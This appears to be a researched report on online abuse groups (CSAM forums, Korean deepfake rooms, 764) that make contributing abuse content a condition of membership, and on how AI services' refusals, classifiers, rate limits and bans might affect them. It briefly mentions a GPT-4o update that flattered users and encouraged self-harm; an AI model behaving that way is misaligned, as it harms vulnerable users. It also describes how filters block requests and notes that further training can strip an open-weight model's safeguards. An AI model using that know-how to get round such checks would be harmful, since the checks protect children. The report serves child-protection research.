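# Groups that require members to contribute harmful content, their use of generative AI, and what refusals can do about it

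## What does it mean for a group to make harmful content the price of membership?

In August 2024, a Telegram chat room in South Korea, one of many whose users made and traded sexual deepfakes, required applicants to send 300 illegal photos before joining. Asia Economy's *Repeated Deletions and Quiz Creation... Deepfake Crimes Escalate to Evade Crackdown* bases this account on a reader's screenshot of the room's conditions.

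A group has a contribution requirement when a person must supply content, or proof of an act, to join, stay or rise within it. Some groups that trade child sexual abuse material (CSAM) have worked this way for well over a decade, and so do some newer networks whose members coerce children into hurting themselves. The content used to come from a camera or from someone else's collection. Generative AI, meaning software that makes images, video, sound or text on request, can now produce some of it. This includes CSAM and nonconsensual intimate imagery, which is sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent.

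The requirement to contribute harmful content may give companies that run AI services some influence over groups they otherwise have no contact with. If someone trying to join asks an AI service for the content and it refuses, joining may become harder. It is less clear whether refusals affect the incentive to contribute, and very little research addresses this directly.

### Fees, quotas and ranks

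Groups may require members to contribute harmful content to join, to stay or to rise in rank. Dreamboard, a private bulletin board for CSAM that investigators began to target in December 2009, had all three requirements. The US Justice Department describes its rules in *Third Dreamboard Member Sentenced to Life in Prison*, a press release about one of the 72 people charged.

Applicants to the board had to upload CSAM with their application. According to court records reported in The Washington Times (2011), this rule served to keep out police and other outsiders. Once admitted, members had to post more images every 50 days or risk expulsion, according to *Assistant Attorney General Lanny A. Breuer Speaks at Operation Delego Press Conference*. The board had four ranks, and members of higher rank could open more of its material. Members rose by supplying a large number of images, by supplying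 images that nobody on the board had seen before, or by producing the material themselves. Only producers could reach the top rank.

These forms require different amounts and kinds of content. A newcomer can meet a one-time entry requirement from an old collection, while a quota gradually uses that collection up. A ranking system that rewards new material makes old material nearly useless for promotion. This does the most damage, because before generative AI the main way to get new material was for somebody to abuse a child. The Justice Department described Dreamboard's posting rules as designed to encourage such abuse, and investigators found evidence that members were abusing at least 38 children. Groups can also combine these forms. The Korean room listed continuous uploading among its conditions, so it had a quota as well as an entry requirement.

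### What the definition leaves out

Plenty of harmful content circulates without any contribution requirement, most simply when users can pay for it. Kidflix, a CSAM streaming platform that drew 1.8 million users, as ThePrint reported, ran on tokens. Users could buy tokens with cryptocurrency or earn them by uploading material, checking video titles and sorting videos into categories, according to Europol's *Global crackdown on Kidflix*. Kidflix therefore gave users an incentive to contribute but didn't require it. This matters to anyone trying to interfere, because users who can no longer upload can still buy tokens.

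Other sharing is voluntary. *Harm without limits* (2026), from the British hotline the Internet Watch Foundation, describes offenders on dark web forums trading image collections and AI tools so that others can build on them. Some of the threads had tens of thousands of views. Prestige probably plays a part, but a forum where members admire generosity differs from one that expels members for failing to upload.

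It can be hard to tell whether a group requires harmful content or only encourages it. The network 764 appeared around 2020 and later splintered into many offshoots. In a public warning, *Violent Online Groups Extort Minors to Self-Harm*, the FBI reported that a majority of such groups require prospective members to stream or upload footage of victims whom they have driven to self-harm or violence. Rottweiler, Harms and colleagues write in *Prosecuting 764*, a brief on US federal cases, that many of the groups encourage members to share such footage. Both descriptions may well be right, since the offshoots can have different rules. Encouragement meets the definition only if people who ignore it are refused entry or lose membership or rank.

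Extortion is the practice most easily confused with a contribution requirement, partly because the same groups do both. In extortion, someone threatens a victim until the victim produces the content, whereas a contribution requirement is a rule that a group imposes on its own members and applicants. According to a March 2025 FBI notice, members of 764 and similar networks use threats and blackmail to make minors record sexual acts or self-harm, then circulate the footage within the network as a means of further control. The two practices combine when a newcomer extorts a child to get footage to contribute, and the newcomer receives the credit for it. The FBI names status as the main motive, along with notoriety.

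The same person can be both a victim of such a group and a source of its harmful content. Speakers in an episode of the FBI podcast *Inside the FBI* describe networks that push children into producing abuse material and, in some cases, into sexually exploiting their own siblings. This complicates matters for an AI company, because the person typing a forbidden request may be a willing applicant or may be a frightened child acting under orders.

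### How a request passes through an AI service

The company that provides a commercial image generator runs the model on its own computers. Every request for a picture has to go through them, so the provider can add checks along the way.

A user either signs in to the service directly or uses another firm's app, which passes the request on from its own account. The first check is often a rate limit, which caps how many requests or outputs an account may have in a given time. OpenAI's developer documentation lists limits in units such as requests or images per minute, and gives three reasons for them: to stop people from flooding the service, to share capacity fairly and to manage the load on the machines. None of these reasons concerns what the images show. The limits apply to an organisation or project rather than to each person, so everyone who uses the same app shares one allowance. OpenAI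 advises app developers to add caps for individual users, with a hard stop or a manual review for those who exceed them. A cap mostly slows a contribution down. At a hypothetical 50 images a day, a batch of 300 takes six days.

A classifier, a separate program that labels a request or an output as allowed or forbidden, then checks the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a service with more than one layer of classifiers. A language model first compares the request with the company's policies, before anything reaches the image generator. A second system then checks the text together with any picture the user has uploaded. If the request passes, the image model makes the picture, and the second system checks it before the user sees it. The provider can also log requests and outputs for software and staff to review later.

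A refusal is the model or its filters declining a single request. This can happen before the model runs, inside the model (developers train many models to decline certain requests) or after the picture exists. OpenAI's own test suggests that blocking sexual images depends heavily on the filters. Staff wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden images and counted the results. For one of the two models in the release, 10.4% of the sexual prompts ended in a harmless picture, the filters blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% produced forbidden pictures that the filters missed. Of the hateful prompts, 87.7% ended in a harmless picture and the filters blocked only 11.9%.

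Those figures cover a fixed set of test prompts and sexual content in general. The same table for CSAM would be very hard to produce, because generating the material is a crime in the United States, even for a test. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat this as one of the main obstacles to applying ordinary AI safety methods to child protection. Developers test stand-in concepts or skip such tests, and there are no standard sets of test material.

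An account-level signal is evidence from an account's history or its links to other accounts, rather than from a single request. OpenAI explains in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post about violence, that a message can look harmless alone while a pattern across conversations does not. Software flags the account, trained staff read the context, and OpenAI can ban the account and the same person's other accounts. Past and repeat violations count towards the penalty, according to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*.

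Under the policy in OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), staff report every attempt to upload or request CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, and immediately ban the account. An investigations team looks for banned users who open new accounts. When a request comes through a developer's app, the provider may not know which of the app's users made it. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* therefore asks developers to attach a safety identifier, a scrambled code that stays the same for each end user.

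Controls differ greatly in their consequences for the user. A refusal denies them one picture, a rate limit delays them, and a ban with a report may lead to police involvement.

### Models with no checkpoints

A provider controls none of this when the user runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. On a private computer, the user doesn't have to sign in, the only rate limit is the machine's speed, and any log belongs to the user. The user can also leave off any classifier the developer packaged with the model. Training to refuse is somewhat harder to remove because it is part of the files themselves, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model.

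The developer also cannot take the model back. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. One was an update to GPT-4o, which ran on the company's own servers. When the update turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do this with the other release, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

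A company that hosts an open-weight model on its own servers can install every check described above, but an offender who runs the same files on a home computer faces none of them. The offender also loses little quality by working at home, since the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

Kale and colleagues find that most AI-made abuse material already comes from open-source models, which limits what any refusal can achieve. Internet Watch Foundation analysts have also seen offenders warn one another against using cloud services, for fear of being traced. Both findings concern offenders in general. A newcomer with a deadline and no technical skill may behave differently from a forum regular and may turn to a commercial service.

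### What it would mean to disrupt the incentive

Even when a request goes through a provider's system, the provider sees only the words, the picture and the account's history. It does not have the group's rules, and it cannot tell whether the picture was for private use, for sale, for tormenting a classmate or for getting into a chat room. It also doesn't learn whether the group accepted the picture or what the sender got in return. The Dreamboard prosecutors could read that group's rules and ranks, but a seized message board holds no record of the requests that an AI service turned down.

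In a very simple model, a newcomer contributes when membership seems worth more than the effort, money and risk involved. Refusals and rate limits make one way of getting the content harder, but they don't change the value of membership, which the group sets. Their effect depends on how hard the easiest remaining route is. A refusal changes little for someone who has an old collection or a model on a home computer, and it could make things worse if the person's next-easiest route is to coerce a child. These are inferences from the model, and nobody has measured the effects.

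"Disrupting the incentive" could then mean several things, most obviously that fewer harmful contributions reach the group. A provider's count of blocked requests does not measure this, since a blocked user may get the content elsewhere.

It could also mean fewer entrants, because some people would give up on joining. That would help even if the remaining members uploaded as much as ever, since fewer people would be subject to the group's quota and ranks. But a group that runs short of newcomers can lower its entry requirement, for example from 300 photos to 30, so that contributions fall but the number of entrants may not.

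The requirement could also stop serving the group. If it exists partly to keep out police and the merely curious, it works only as long as they find it hard to meet. If synthetic content is easy to make, outsiders could meet the requirement about as easily as anyone else. A flood of synthetic images would weaken the requirement as a test but increase the number of contributions, and a provider that keeps such images scarce may be helping the test work. That doesn't justify letting the images through, because they harm the people they depict no matter who receives them. But a provider could block nearly every forbidden request and still leave the requirement as useful to the group as it was before.

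## Which online abuse groups demand contributions, and what do they demand?

Most of the evidence on contribution requirements concerns CSAM forums on the darkweb (the part of the internet that people can reach only with software that hides who they are), South Korean sites and chat rooms that trade nonconsensual intimate imagery, and the loose English-speaking networks known as the Com, which include 764. Some of these groups demand images, some demand proof of an act, and at least one mainly wanted money. Many of the largest admit most visitors without requiring a contribution.

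### Darkweb forums

Researchers can't lawfully enter a live CSAM forum, so the closest look at how one works comes from police seizures. In *A Crime Script Analysis of CSAM Fora on the Darkweb*, Van der Bruggen and Blokland (2021) studied four English-language forums that a Dutch-led investigation had closed. The forums had between 12,215 and 105,650 members, and the data run from 2009 to 2014. A crime script describes each step of an offence, from preparation to covering tracks. The researchers randomly sampled up to 100 posts from each section of each forum, and van der Bruggen sorted the thread titles by step. They then compared the result with police interviews of a man, later convicted, who had helped run a large forum.

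On most of the forums, a newcomer could open the great majority of the illegal material after choosing a nickname and a password. Newcomers only sometimes had to apply for access to the rest, by writing a post that met the forum's posting rules. Staff could enforce these rules down to details such as titles. One reply held up a member's post with the request "Please change your title to something more descriptive of what you posted." Staff may have cared about titles because badly labelled files are hard for other members to find.

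Contributions mattered more for members who wanted promotion. The forums had between 3 and 12 formal statuses, such as registered member, VIP, moderator and administrator. On some forums, members who shared new or unique material could get into special areas, where rarer material circulated and the better-known members talked. According to one post, heavy posting would not make members VIPs, and they had to ask an administrator. The convicted man told police that members seeking promotion also needed a record of good behaviour, and sometimes promotion came only by recommendation or invitation. Members could also lose rank, judging from a thread about regaining VIP status after a demotion.

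He also said that the extra requirements for some material were there to discourage police, spammers and lurkers (people who look but never post), and to make sure that members were serious. Few people who ran such a forum have ever explained its rules to outsiders, so his explanation is valuable, but it is one suspect's account of his own conduct. In one of the seized posts, an administrator told fellow moderators to assume that the police were already inside, so at least one person in charge didn't think the rules kept the police out.

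The mood on these forums was mostly friendly. Members welcomed newcomers, thanked people who shared material and wrote tutorials for beginners. Van der Bruggen and Blokland found only a little competition, among members trying to rise, and the convicted man recalled some jealousy after his own promotion. People who upload may want thanks or reputation as much as access, a motive that can't be seen from a forum's written rules.

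The totals also make it unlikely that every member had to post. One forum had 33,130 members but only 11,250 posts, so at least 21,880 accounts, about two-thirds, had never posted, unless staff had deleted very large numbers of posts. The other three forums averaged between 2.5 and 4 posts per member, and a core of regulars probably wrote most of them.

A later study, *Even "lurkers" download* (Van der Bruggen, Van Balen and colleagues, 2022), measured silent members' activity directly. Its data came from a different forum, the largest of its time, which ran for about eight months from August 2014. The board was open, so registered members didn't have to contribute anything to reach the material. Of its 417,438 accounts, 14,088 (3.4%) ever posted in public. For two weeks in early 2015, while a federal law enforcement agency was monitoring the site, the data also included every click. In that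 time 97,178 members logged in, and 93.6% of them tried to download something. Members who logged in averaged about 77 attempts each, for a total of more than 7.4 million.

These percentages describe different populations. The 3.4% is a share of everyone who registered over eight months, and more than half of those people spent less than an hour on the site in total. Even if every poster came from the remaining accounts, only about 7% of those accounts posted, though this figure leaves out private messages and hidden areas. The 93.6% is a share of people who were active during two weeks, and a click on a link doesn't prove that a file arrived. One person could also hold several accounts.

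Even so, a forum with no contribution requirement grew larger than all its rivals, with about 14,000 accounts posting. Requiring contributions is therefore not the only way to maintain a supply of CSAM. Lurking is also normal on ordinary online platforms, where lurkers make up about 90% of users, according to research cited by van der Bruggen and colleagues.

The open board may also have had closed sections. Its busiest section had 73,468 visitors in the two weeks, while one titled "Applications" had 12. Ordinary members probably couldn't see "Applications", and it is unclear what people applied for there.

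Kidflix sat between an open board and a closed one, since users could earn tokens through uploads or chores, or buy them. Selling tokens sets it apart from most darkweb forums, which van der Bruggen and Blokland describe as places for barter with no commercial aim. Dreamboard remains the strictest well-documented case. It required CSAM at application and again every 50 days. None of the four forums in the crime script study appears to have made such demands of all its members.

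### South Korean sites and chat rooms

*My Body is Not Your Porn* (Cha, Jang and colleagues, 2026) traces digital sexual violence in South Korea from the videotapes of the 1990s to the deepfakes of the 2020s. It draws on 47 academic papers, 59 press articles and the relevant laws. The accuracy of its account of entry rules therefore depends on the reporting behind it, some of which concerns a different period.

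Soranet, a pornography site that relaunched as a membership portal in 2003, had more than a million users over its lifetime. Only "creators" could participate fully, and users became creators by submitting voyeuristic images, such as hidden-camera footage of women. Creators then earned promotion by producing more severe content. Cha and colleagues take the entry rule from a 2015 Sports Hankook article about a television investigation, and the promotion rule from a Media Today article the same year. Both articles appeared while the site was still running, which makes them stronger evidence, but neither is a court record.

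Other users seem to have done much of the judging on Soranet. High-ranking creators received more views and comments, and other members praised them as pioneers. Some users also organised sexual assaults through the site, and the men who took part sent photographs as proof, which also gave them status. The group was therefore asking for evidence of a crime as well as images to look at.

The Nth room is a weaker example of a group that demands contributions than its reputation suggests. Two student journalists uncovered this network of Telegram chat rooms in 2019. Its operators blackmailed girls and women into making sexual material, so their supply didn't depend on members' uploads. They mostly wanted money from members. Free rooms advertised the paid ones, where entry typically cost a gift certificate worth about 20,000 won (roughly $13.50), and further payments bought more content or privileges.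 This may be the price of a successor, because Cha and colleagues cite a 2022 article in the newspaper Hankyoreh about such rooms thriving again.

Members of the Nth room also collected "experience points" and held ranks with names like "citizen" and "public official". Cha and colleagues call this a deliberate gamification of participation, but they don't specify how members earned the points. It may have been by uploading, paying or just being active.

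Many of the deepfake rooms of summer 2024 required interviews, pictures of victims, or proof that the applicant belonged to a particular institution, such as a graduation photo or an identity card. Cha and colleagues place these checks in the period of the Nth room, but their source is a Hankook Ilbo report from August 2024, five years after the Nth room came to light. The checks also make more sense in the deepfake rooms, because many of those rooms targeted women whom the members knew from school, university or work, and a graduation photo shows that an applicant has access to such women.

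The most elaborate demands came from a room whose members targeted female soldiers. Asia Economy's *Strip Female Soldiers and Destroy Them* reports that the room had more than 900 members and describes its rules based on images circulating on social media. Applicants had to send the operator a photo of a servicewoman in uniform, along with her phone number, unit, rank and age. They also had to send her a humiliating message and supply a picture of her reaction. Cha and colleagues, drawing on Hankook Ilbo, add that applicants had to submit their own service records and that the administrators chose which woman received the message.

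This room existed to make deepfakes, but a newcomer could meet all of those conditions without using AI. The photo was ordinary, and the sexual fake came later. The harassment had to involve a real woman, and the service record identified the applicant. South Korea's armed forces tried to cut off the supply of photos by hiding staff ID pictures on their intranet, according to Army Technology, though an official said it was not known whether anyone had misused pictures from there.

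According to Asia Economy, the chat room that asked for 300 illegal photos required them to show someone who appeared to be a teacher, and applicants also had to own a large stock of deepfake pornography, pass an interview and be enrolled in high school. The last condition meant the room was recruiting teenagers, which fits the police figures in The Korea Times' *More Koreans fall victim to deepfake sex crimes* (2024). Teenagers made up 75.8% of suspects in deepfake crimes in 2023.

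To join another room in the same Asia Economy report, applicants only had to complete a sentence about feminists correctly. The quiz may show whether an applicant shares the group's contempt for women, or at least knows its jargon, but it yields no new material and creates no new victim. Groups evidently have easier ways to screen applicants than demanding images.

The strict conditions for joining these rooms may have been partly a reaction to exposure. After a scandal over deepfakes of students at Inha University, the military room's operator announced that "for the time being" nobody could join without sending the humiliating message. Asia Economy described the interview rooms as a new development during the August 2024 police crackdown, when other rooms were closing and reopening. If so, reports from that month describe the rooms when they were most guarded, and make such rules look more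 common than they were.

Much larger rooms demanded far less of their users. The Korea Times reported that one with nearly 227,000 users made fake nudes automatically, giving the first two away and charging $0.49 for each additional one. In a single search, Yonhap News Agency found more than 100 channels sharing such material, according to Asia News Network's *President Yoon vows crackdown on deepfake porn as digital sex crime surges*. A channel with about 133,400 subscribers turned photos of victims into sexual images for users, who supplied the photos as customers.

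Members of the Vigilantes, a smaller group on Telegram, gained rank by recruiting new victims or sharing abusive material, The Independent reported. Kim Nok-wan, who called himself "Pastor", ran the group from 2020 and gave members church titles such as deacon and evangelist. South Korea's Supreme Court made his life sentence final on 10 September 2026. Financial News (2026) gives the number of victims as 234, while Korea JoongAng Daily's *Life sentence upheld for Telegram-based sex crime network leader* gives 261. An earlier Financial News report counted 13 members under Kim, including middle and high school students.

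The Vigilantes' ranks may have had little effect on how the group was run. Herald Business' *Acquitted on criminal organization charges* reports that a court found the group had too little structure to count as a criminal organisation, although the charges behind Kim's life sentence included organising a criminal group.

The Vigilantes also preyed on newcomers to other groups. Kim threatened to expose men who were trying to enter secret rooms for sexual fakes of people they knew, the Associated Press reported. One of his accomplices managed a channel that published the personal details of people who had left, according to Asia Economy. This casts some doubt on advertised entry conditions in general. When a room's operators ask for an applicant's real name or evidence of a crime, the applicant can't easily tell whether they are testing him or collecting blackmail material from someone who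 is unlikely to go to the police.

### The Com and 764

The Com, short for "the Community", is a loose collection of thousands of English-speaking people, many of them minors. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Exposes The Com's Criminal Activities and Involvement of Minors* lists offences ranging from the extortion of children to ransomware, and motives including money, notoriety and ideology. The Com's many subgroups are unlikely to share a single entry requirement, since a ransomware group, for example, has no obvious use for footage of a child in distress.

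The evidence that groups require contributions is strongest for 764 and similar groups. Much of it rests on one sentence in a September 2023 warning, in which the FBI said that a majority of these groups demand footage of coerced victims from prospective members. The footage could show self-harm or cruelty to animals. The FBI didn't say how many groups make up this majority or how it learned their rules. It presumably relied on investigations and victims' accounts, which would provide more information about groups it already knew about.

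A second FBI notice, from March 2025, describes the same kind of coercion but doesn't mention an entry requirement. The omission may be a matter of drafting, and it doesn't show that the groups dropped the requirement. Rottweiler and colleagues' brief on the prosecutions mentions encouragement but no requirement. In the March notice, the FBI also describes motives as highly individual, saying that some offenders want to cause fear and chaos, while others may want sexual gratification, status or a sense of belonging.

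In 2025, US prosecutors charged two alleged leaders of a subgroup known as 764 Inferno. The US Department of Justice alleges that the two men and others compiled CSAM and violent material into collections called "Lorebooks", which people in the network stored in encrypted vaults, traded as a kind of currency, and used to recruit members or keep their own standing. The department also alleges that the leaders set expectations for producing content and taught others how to groom children.

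If the allegations are right, content did more than get people into this subgroup, because a member with a large collection could go on trading it after joining. The expectations for production sound like a quota, though a less exact one than Dreamboard's 50-day rule. The claim that members used Lorebooks to recruit is ambiguous. A leader might show a collection to attract newcomers, or a newcomer might hand one over to get in, and only the latter would be a contribution requirement.

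People can also gain status through other kinds of violence. Raw Story's *Trump admin hails charges for leaders of 764 child exploitation terror group* quotes the extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino on a person accused of at least two knife attacks in Sweden. Argentino wrote that the accused posted recordings of the attacks on Telegram to gain status and to promote the Swedish branch of No Lives Matter, a group allied with 764. A person can seek status this way without anyone having demanded the attacks.

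In the best-known case of 2026, a US judge sentenced a 27-year-old Tennessee man to 77 years in prison on 19 August (ABC News, *'Most prolific' member of online extremist network 764 sentenced to 77 years*, 2026). CBS News' *Member of online extremist network "764" gets record 77 years in prison* (2026) says he produced and distributed material that involved child sexual exploitation and animal cruelty, which closely matches the FBI's notices. But the offences would look alike whether a person made such material to join the group, to rise within it or for gratification, so this case leaves the same question open.

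Reports of this kind of abuse are rising. The US clearing house NCMEC received more than 1,300 reports linked to violent online groups in 2024, and another 1,000 in the first half of 2025. Most of the victims were girls aged 14 to 17, and the offenders included both minors and adults. These counts reflect how often the abuse comes to light, not how many groups demand footage, since one group can account for many reports.

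There is good evidence that members of 764 gain status by contributing content, because the FBI, prosecutors and Argentino all describe it. The evidence that people must contribute content to join is weaker. Some groups very probably require it, and the FBI thought in 2023 that most did.

### The demands side by side

| Group | What it asked for | Who judged it | What it bought | Needed for entry? |
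|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four seized forums, 2009–2014 | Sometimes an application post; new or rare material for some privileges | Moderators and administrators | Fuller access, higher rank | Sometimes, for part of the forum |
| Open board, 2014–2015 | Nothing | Nobody | – | No |
| Kidflix | Uploads, chores or money | Partly users, who checked titles | Viewing tokens | No |
| Soranet | Voyeuristic images, then more severe ones | Largely other users | "Creator" status and recognition | For full participation |
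| Nth room | Mostly money | Room operators | Paid rooms and extra content | Payment only, for paid rooms |
| Military room, 2024 | A woman's photo and details, proof of harassment, the applicant's service record | Room operator | Entry | Yes |
| 300-photo room, 2024 | Illegal photos, a stock of deepfakes, continuous uploading | An interviewer | Entry | Yes |
| Vigilantes, 2020–2025 | New victims or abusive material | Unclear | Higher rank | Unclear |
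| 764 and similar groups | Footage of coerced victims | Leaders and other members | Status, and often entry | In most groups, according to the FBI in 2023 |

### How common are strict requirements?

Nobody has counted abuse groups by their entry rules, and the groups that police seize or journalists report on are not a random sample. Van der Bruggen and Blokland chose forums with at least 10,000 members and 10,000 posts. A group that requires every newcomer to commit a crime will probably grow slowly, so this threshold would tend to exclude it. They also warn that police may not know about smaller or more professional forums. If strict rules keep police out even some of the time, police data will underrepresent the groups that have them.

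Press coverage probably errs in the other direction, because a room that demands 300 photos or the humiliation of a soldier makes a striking story, while an ordinary room with an open link gets attention mainly when it is enormous. Screenshots also show only the rules an operator wrote, and operators may admit newcomers who don't meet them. There is no public count of how many applicants the Korean rooms of 2024 turned away.

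With those biases in mind, strict requirements seem to have been uncommon on large darkweb forums, at least up to 2015. These forums usually gave open access to most material and extra privileges to members who contributed or whom the staff trusted. Practice there may have changed since. Strict requirements seem considerably more common among small groups on chat apps, but the evidence for that comes from a few Korean rooms and the FBI's sentence about 764.

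Strict rules look even rarer if we count people instead of groups, because the open board had over 400 times as many accounts as the military room had members. But larger groups don't necessarily do more harm. The Vigilantes, with 13 members under one leader, had at least 234 victims.

These demands limit what an AI provider could do. Several of the groups asked for things that don't require an image generator, such as money, identity papers, an ordinary photograph or a real woman's reaction to a message. Refusals could do more where a group wants sexual images specifically, as in the 300-photo room. On most of the seized forums, images earned members only promotion, so a person who couldn't produce any could still join and download.

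## Why would a group ask newcomers to commit a crime?

Groups that require every newcomer to break the law presumably get something in return, since the rule scares off people who might have joined and each upload creates more evidence for the police to find. Research on organised crime, religious sects and street gangs suggests four possible benefits: the rule may keep out infiltrators, give members a hold over one another, exclude people who take without contributing, or bring in content.

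One rule can serve several of these purposes at once. In an interview excerpted by The Society Pages (2009), the sociologist Diego Gambetta described internet paedophile rings that ask new members for previously unknown photographs. The ring gains the photographs, and the newcomer incriminates himself by sending them, which suggests he probably isn't an undercover officer. We therefore can't tell from the rule alone why a group has it.

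### Keeping out infiltrators

Gambetta's *Codes of the Underworld* starts from the problem that criminals can't advertise for partners and have no official body to tell them whom to trust. Talking like a criminal proves little, because outsiders can learn the slang. Joseph Pistone, the FBI agent who infiltrated the New York mafia as "Donnie Brasco", wrote that "everybody is suspicious of everybody else until you prove yourself" (reproduced from the book's first chapter in *Criminal ISO other criminals*).

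Criminals therefore look for a costly signal, meaning an act that shows commitment because an uncommitted person would find the sacrifice or risk too great. Time in prison is one example. Other people can confirm it, and many criminal organisations admit only people who have served a sentence, according to Duck of Minerva's *Book Review* (2010). The economist Michael Spence made this kind of reasoning famous in the 1970s with the example of schooling. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but can learn something from a degree if able people find it easier to earn. Economists call this signalling when the applicant chooses to send the signal, and screening when the other side sets the test, as a group does when it requires a contribution.

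The test works under a simple condition. Let V be what membership is worth, c what the contribution costs a committed newcomer, and k what it costs an infiltrator. The requirement separates the two when

c ≤ V < k.

The committed newcomer then finds membership worth the price and the infiltrator doesn't.

Each cost has two parts. The first, p, is the time, money and skill needed to get the content, which we assume for now is the same for everyone. The second covers everything else, such as the risk of arrest, a guilty conscience or a ruined career, and differs from person to person. This second part is a for the committed newcomer and b for the outsider, so c = p + a and k = p + b. In the invented example below, membership is worth 100, and p falls from 60 to 5 when a cheap image generator becomes available.

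| Person | Other costs | Total when content costs 60 | Total when content costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed newcomer | 10 | 70: joins | 15: joins |
| Curious outsider | 50 | 110: stays out | 55: joins |
| Police officer | 190 | 250: stays out | 195: stays out |

The condition can be rearranged as V − b < p ≤ V − a, so the content must cost more than 50 and no more than 90 to separate committed newcomers from the curious. At 50 or below, the curious join too, and above 90 even the committed give up. The police officer stays out even if the content is free, because the officer's other costs already exceed the value of membership.

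The model leaves out a good deal. A detective on a major case may value access far more than an ordinary member, and would then accept a greater burden to get it. A committed newcomer with an old collection can supply content with almost no effort, while a curious outsider has none to begin with.

### Why the law keeps the price high for police

How much an undercover police officer risks by committing a crime depends on what the law allows, which varies. Joh (2009) writes in *Breaking the Law to Enforce It* that criminals test suspected officers by inviting them to join in a crime. American officers can often accept, because a legal defence covers otherwise criminal acts within their undercover role and prosecutors hardly ever charge them. An Ohio appeals court even approved of an undercover agent smoking marijuana to avoid suspicion. Asking a new customer to smoke is therefore a weak way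 for a drug dealer to detect an officer.

Undercover police are less likely to be allowed to commit crimes with a direct victim. The FBI guidelines that Joh describes forbid undercover agents to take part in violence except in self-defence, and agents need approval from senior officials for any serious crime that the guidelines don't list. These guidelines aren't legally binding and don't cover local police, who make up most of the country's officers. A 2001 Canadian law allows police to break the law when it is reasonable and proportional, but not if the act causes death or bodily harm or violates someone's "sexual integrity". Italy protects officers only for crimes named in a statute. A group that wants to exclude police therefore has reason to demand a crime that officers can't get permission to commit, and sharing CSAM fits that description much better than taking drugs.

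*Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2020), a report from the German parliament's legal affairs committee, records the Christian Democrats' explanation that investigators usually failed to get into platforms for trading CSAM. The platforms regularly asked users to prove their trustworthiness by supplying some, which kept investigators out. The Christian Democrats were arguing for a new police power, so they had reason to stress the obstacle. However, parties that opposed another part of the same bill also supported this power. The Greens said they did so because of what practitioners had told a public hearing, though they still repeated the principle that the state should not commit crimes to solve other crimes.

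The committee answered with a narrow exemption that lets police use wholly artificial images with a court's consent. Groups can respond by changing the test. The Bavarian government's *„Missbrauchsanleitungen“ stehen künftig unter Strafe* (2021) warned that groups might start asking for written instructions on abuse instead, and reported that the law now let police supply those too, within tight limits.

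Outside such exemptions, an image generator changes little for the police, because the law forbids officers to share the image whether it took a month or ten seconds to obtain. This is why k stays high when p falls. Journalists and amateur investigators lack even the legal protection officers have, although those willing to ignore the law may find the test easier than an officer would.

### Holding evidence over one another

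A group also has to worry about people who are sincere when they join but turn informer later. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested a remedy, which the political scientist Henry Farrell summarises in Washington Monthly's *How Violence Is a Source of Trust* (2013). If two criminals each know about a violent act by the other, each can threaten to reveal it if relations sour. Schelling compared this with business, where the right to be sued is one of a firm's most valuable rights because it lets others believe the firm's promises. Criminals can't enforce promises in court, so they rely on evidence of past crimes instead. Under this mutual incrimination, members hold evidence of one another's crimes and none can safely betray the rest.

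Campana and Varese (2013), in *Cooperation in criminal organizations*, tested this idea using wiretaps. Italian police had spent months recording the phone calls of a clan of the Camorra (the Naples mafia) and of a Russian mafia group that had moved to Rome. The data covered about 1,400 contacts among 51 clan members and 295 among 22 members of the Russian group. Campana and Varese noted who spoke to whom, how often, which pairs had shared information about violent acts, and who was related. They then used a statistical test designed for networks, in which one person's ties aren't independent of another's.

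Pairs who had shared information about violence were in contact more often, and this link was stronger than the one for family ties, even in the clan. Campana explains in *A matter of mistrust*, an article for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, that the link also held for work that requires no violence, such as acquiring clean bank accounts. This makes it less likely that the pattern came only from men who carried out attacks together. But the cause could still run the other way, since people who already trust each other are more willing to discuss violence on the telephone. The study also measured ties between existing members, not what newcomers had to do.

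When his men carried out a murder, the Camorra boss told them all to shoot at the same time, and each had to fire at least once, according to a passage that Washington Monthly quotes from the study. This meant that nobody could later testify against the others without incriminating himself.

A contribution requirement often gives the operator more leverage than the newcomer. The newcomer hands over evidence and may get none in return, at least until other members share theirs, so the operator can blackmail the newcomer but not the reverse. The Vigilantes used this leverage when they threatened men who were trying to join secret rooms.

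RCMP adds that information about a crime is compromising only because the state punishes the crime. Plea bargains can therefore weaken members' hold over one another, because someone who expects leniency has less to fear from exposure.

### Keeping out people who only take

In economics, a free rider is someone who enjoys what a group produces without helping to produce it. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, used free riding to explain why religious groups with strange rules and seemingly pointless prohibitions can do so well. His model treats religion as something members produce together, so a half-hearted member reduces what everyone else gets from it. A demanding rule, such as wearing odd clothes or giving up ordinary pleasures, puts half-hearted people off. The members who remain may be better off even though the sacrifice itself produces nothing. Iannaccone applied the same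 model to communes, fraternities, political parties, work groups and families.

A laboratory game by Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues illustrates the mechanism. Each player divides money between a private account and a group fund, and the experimenters multiply whatever goes into the fund. Everyone does best if all players give, but each is tempted to hold back. Players also choose which group to join, and in "high sacrifice" groups they keep a smaller share of the money they put into their private accounts. A player who plans to give everything to the fund loses nothing by joining such a group, while one who plans to hold everything back loses a lot and so has a strong reason to join a different group.

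The theory fits less well for groups that trade files. Copying a file doesn't use it up, so a member who only downloads takes little away from the others, although he may add to the risk that somebody gets caught. The open board of 2014 and 2015 thrived even though very few of its members posted. The other members also want the uploaded files, so an upload is more like a required contribution than a sacrifice that benefits nobody.

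### Getting content

The simplest explanation is that the group wants the material. Members get bored with what they have, and an operator who controls access can require newcomers to contribute something new. This explanation doesn't assume that the group cares who the newcomer is or whether they can be trusted.

All four explanations are compatible with a rule like "send us images", but they lead to different predictions about the rule's details and what the group would accept instead.

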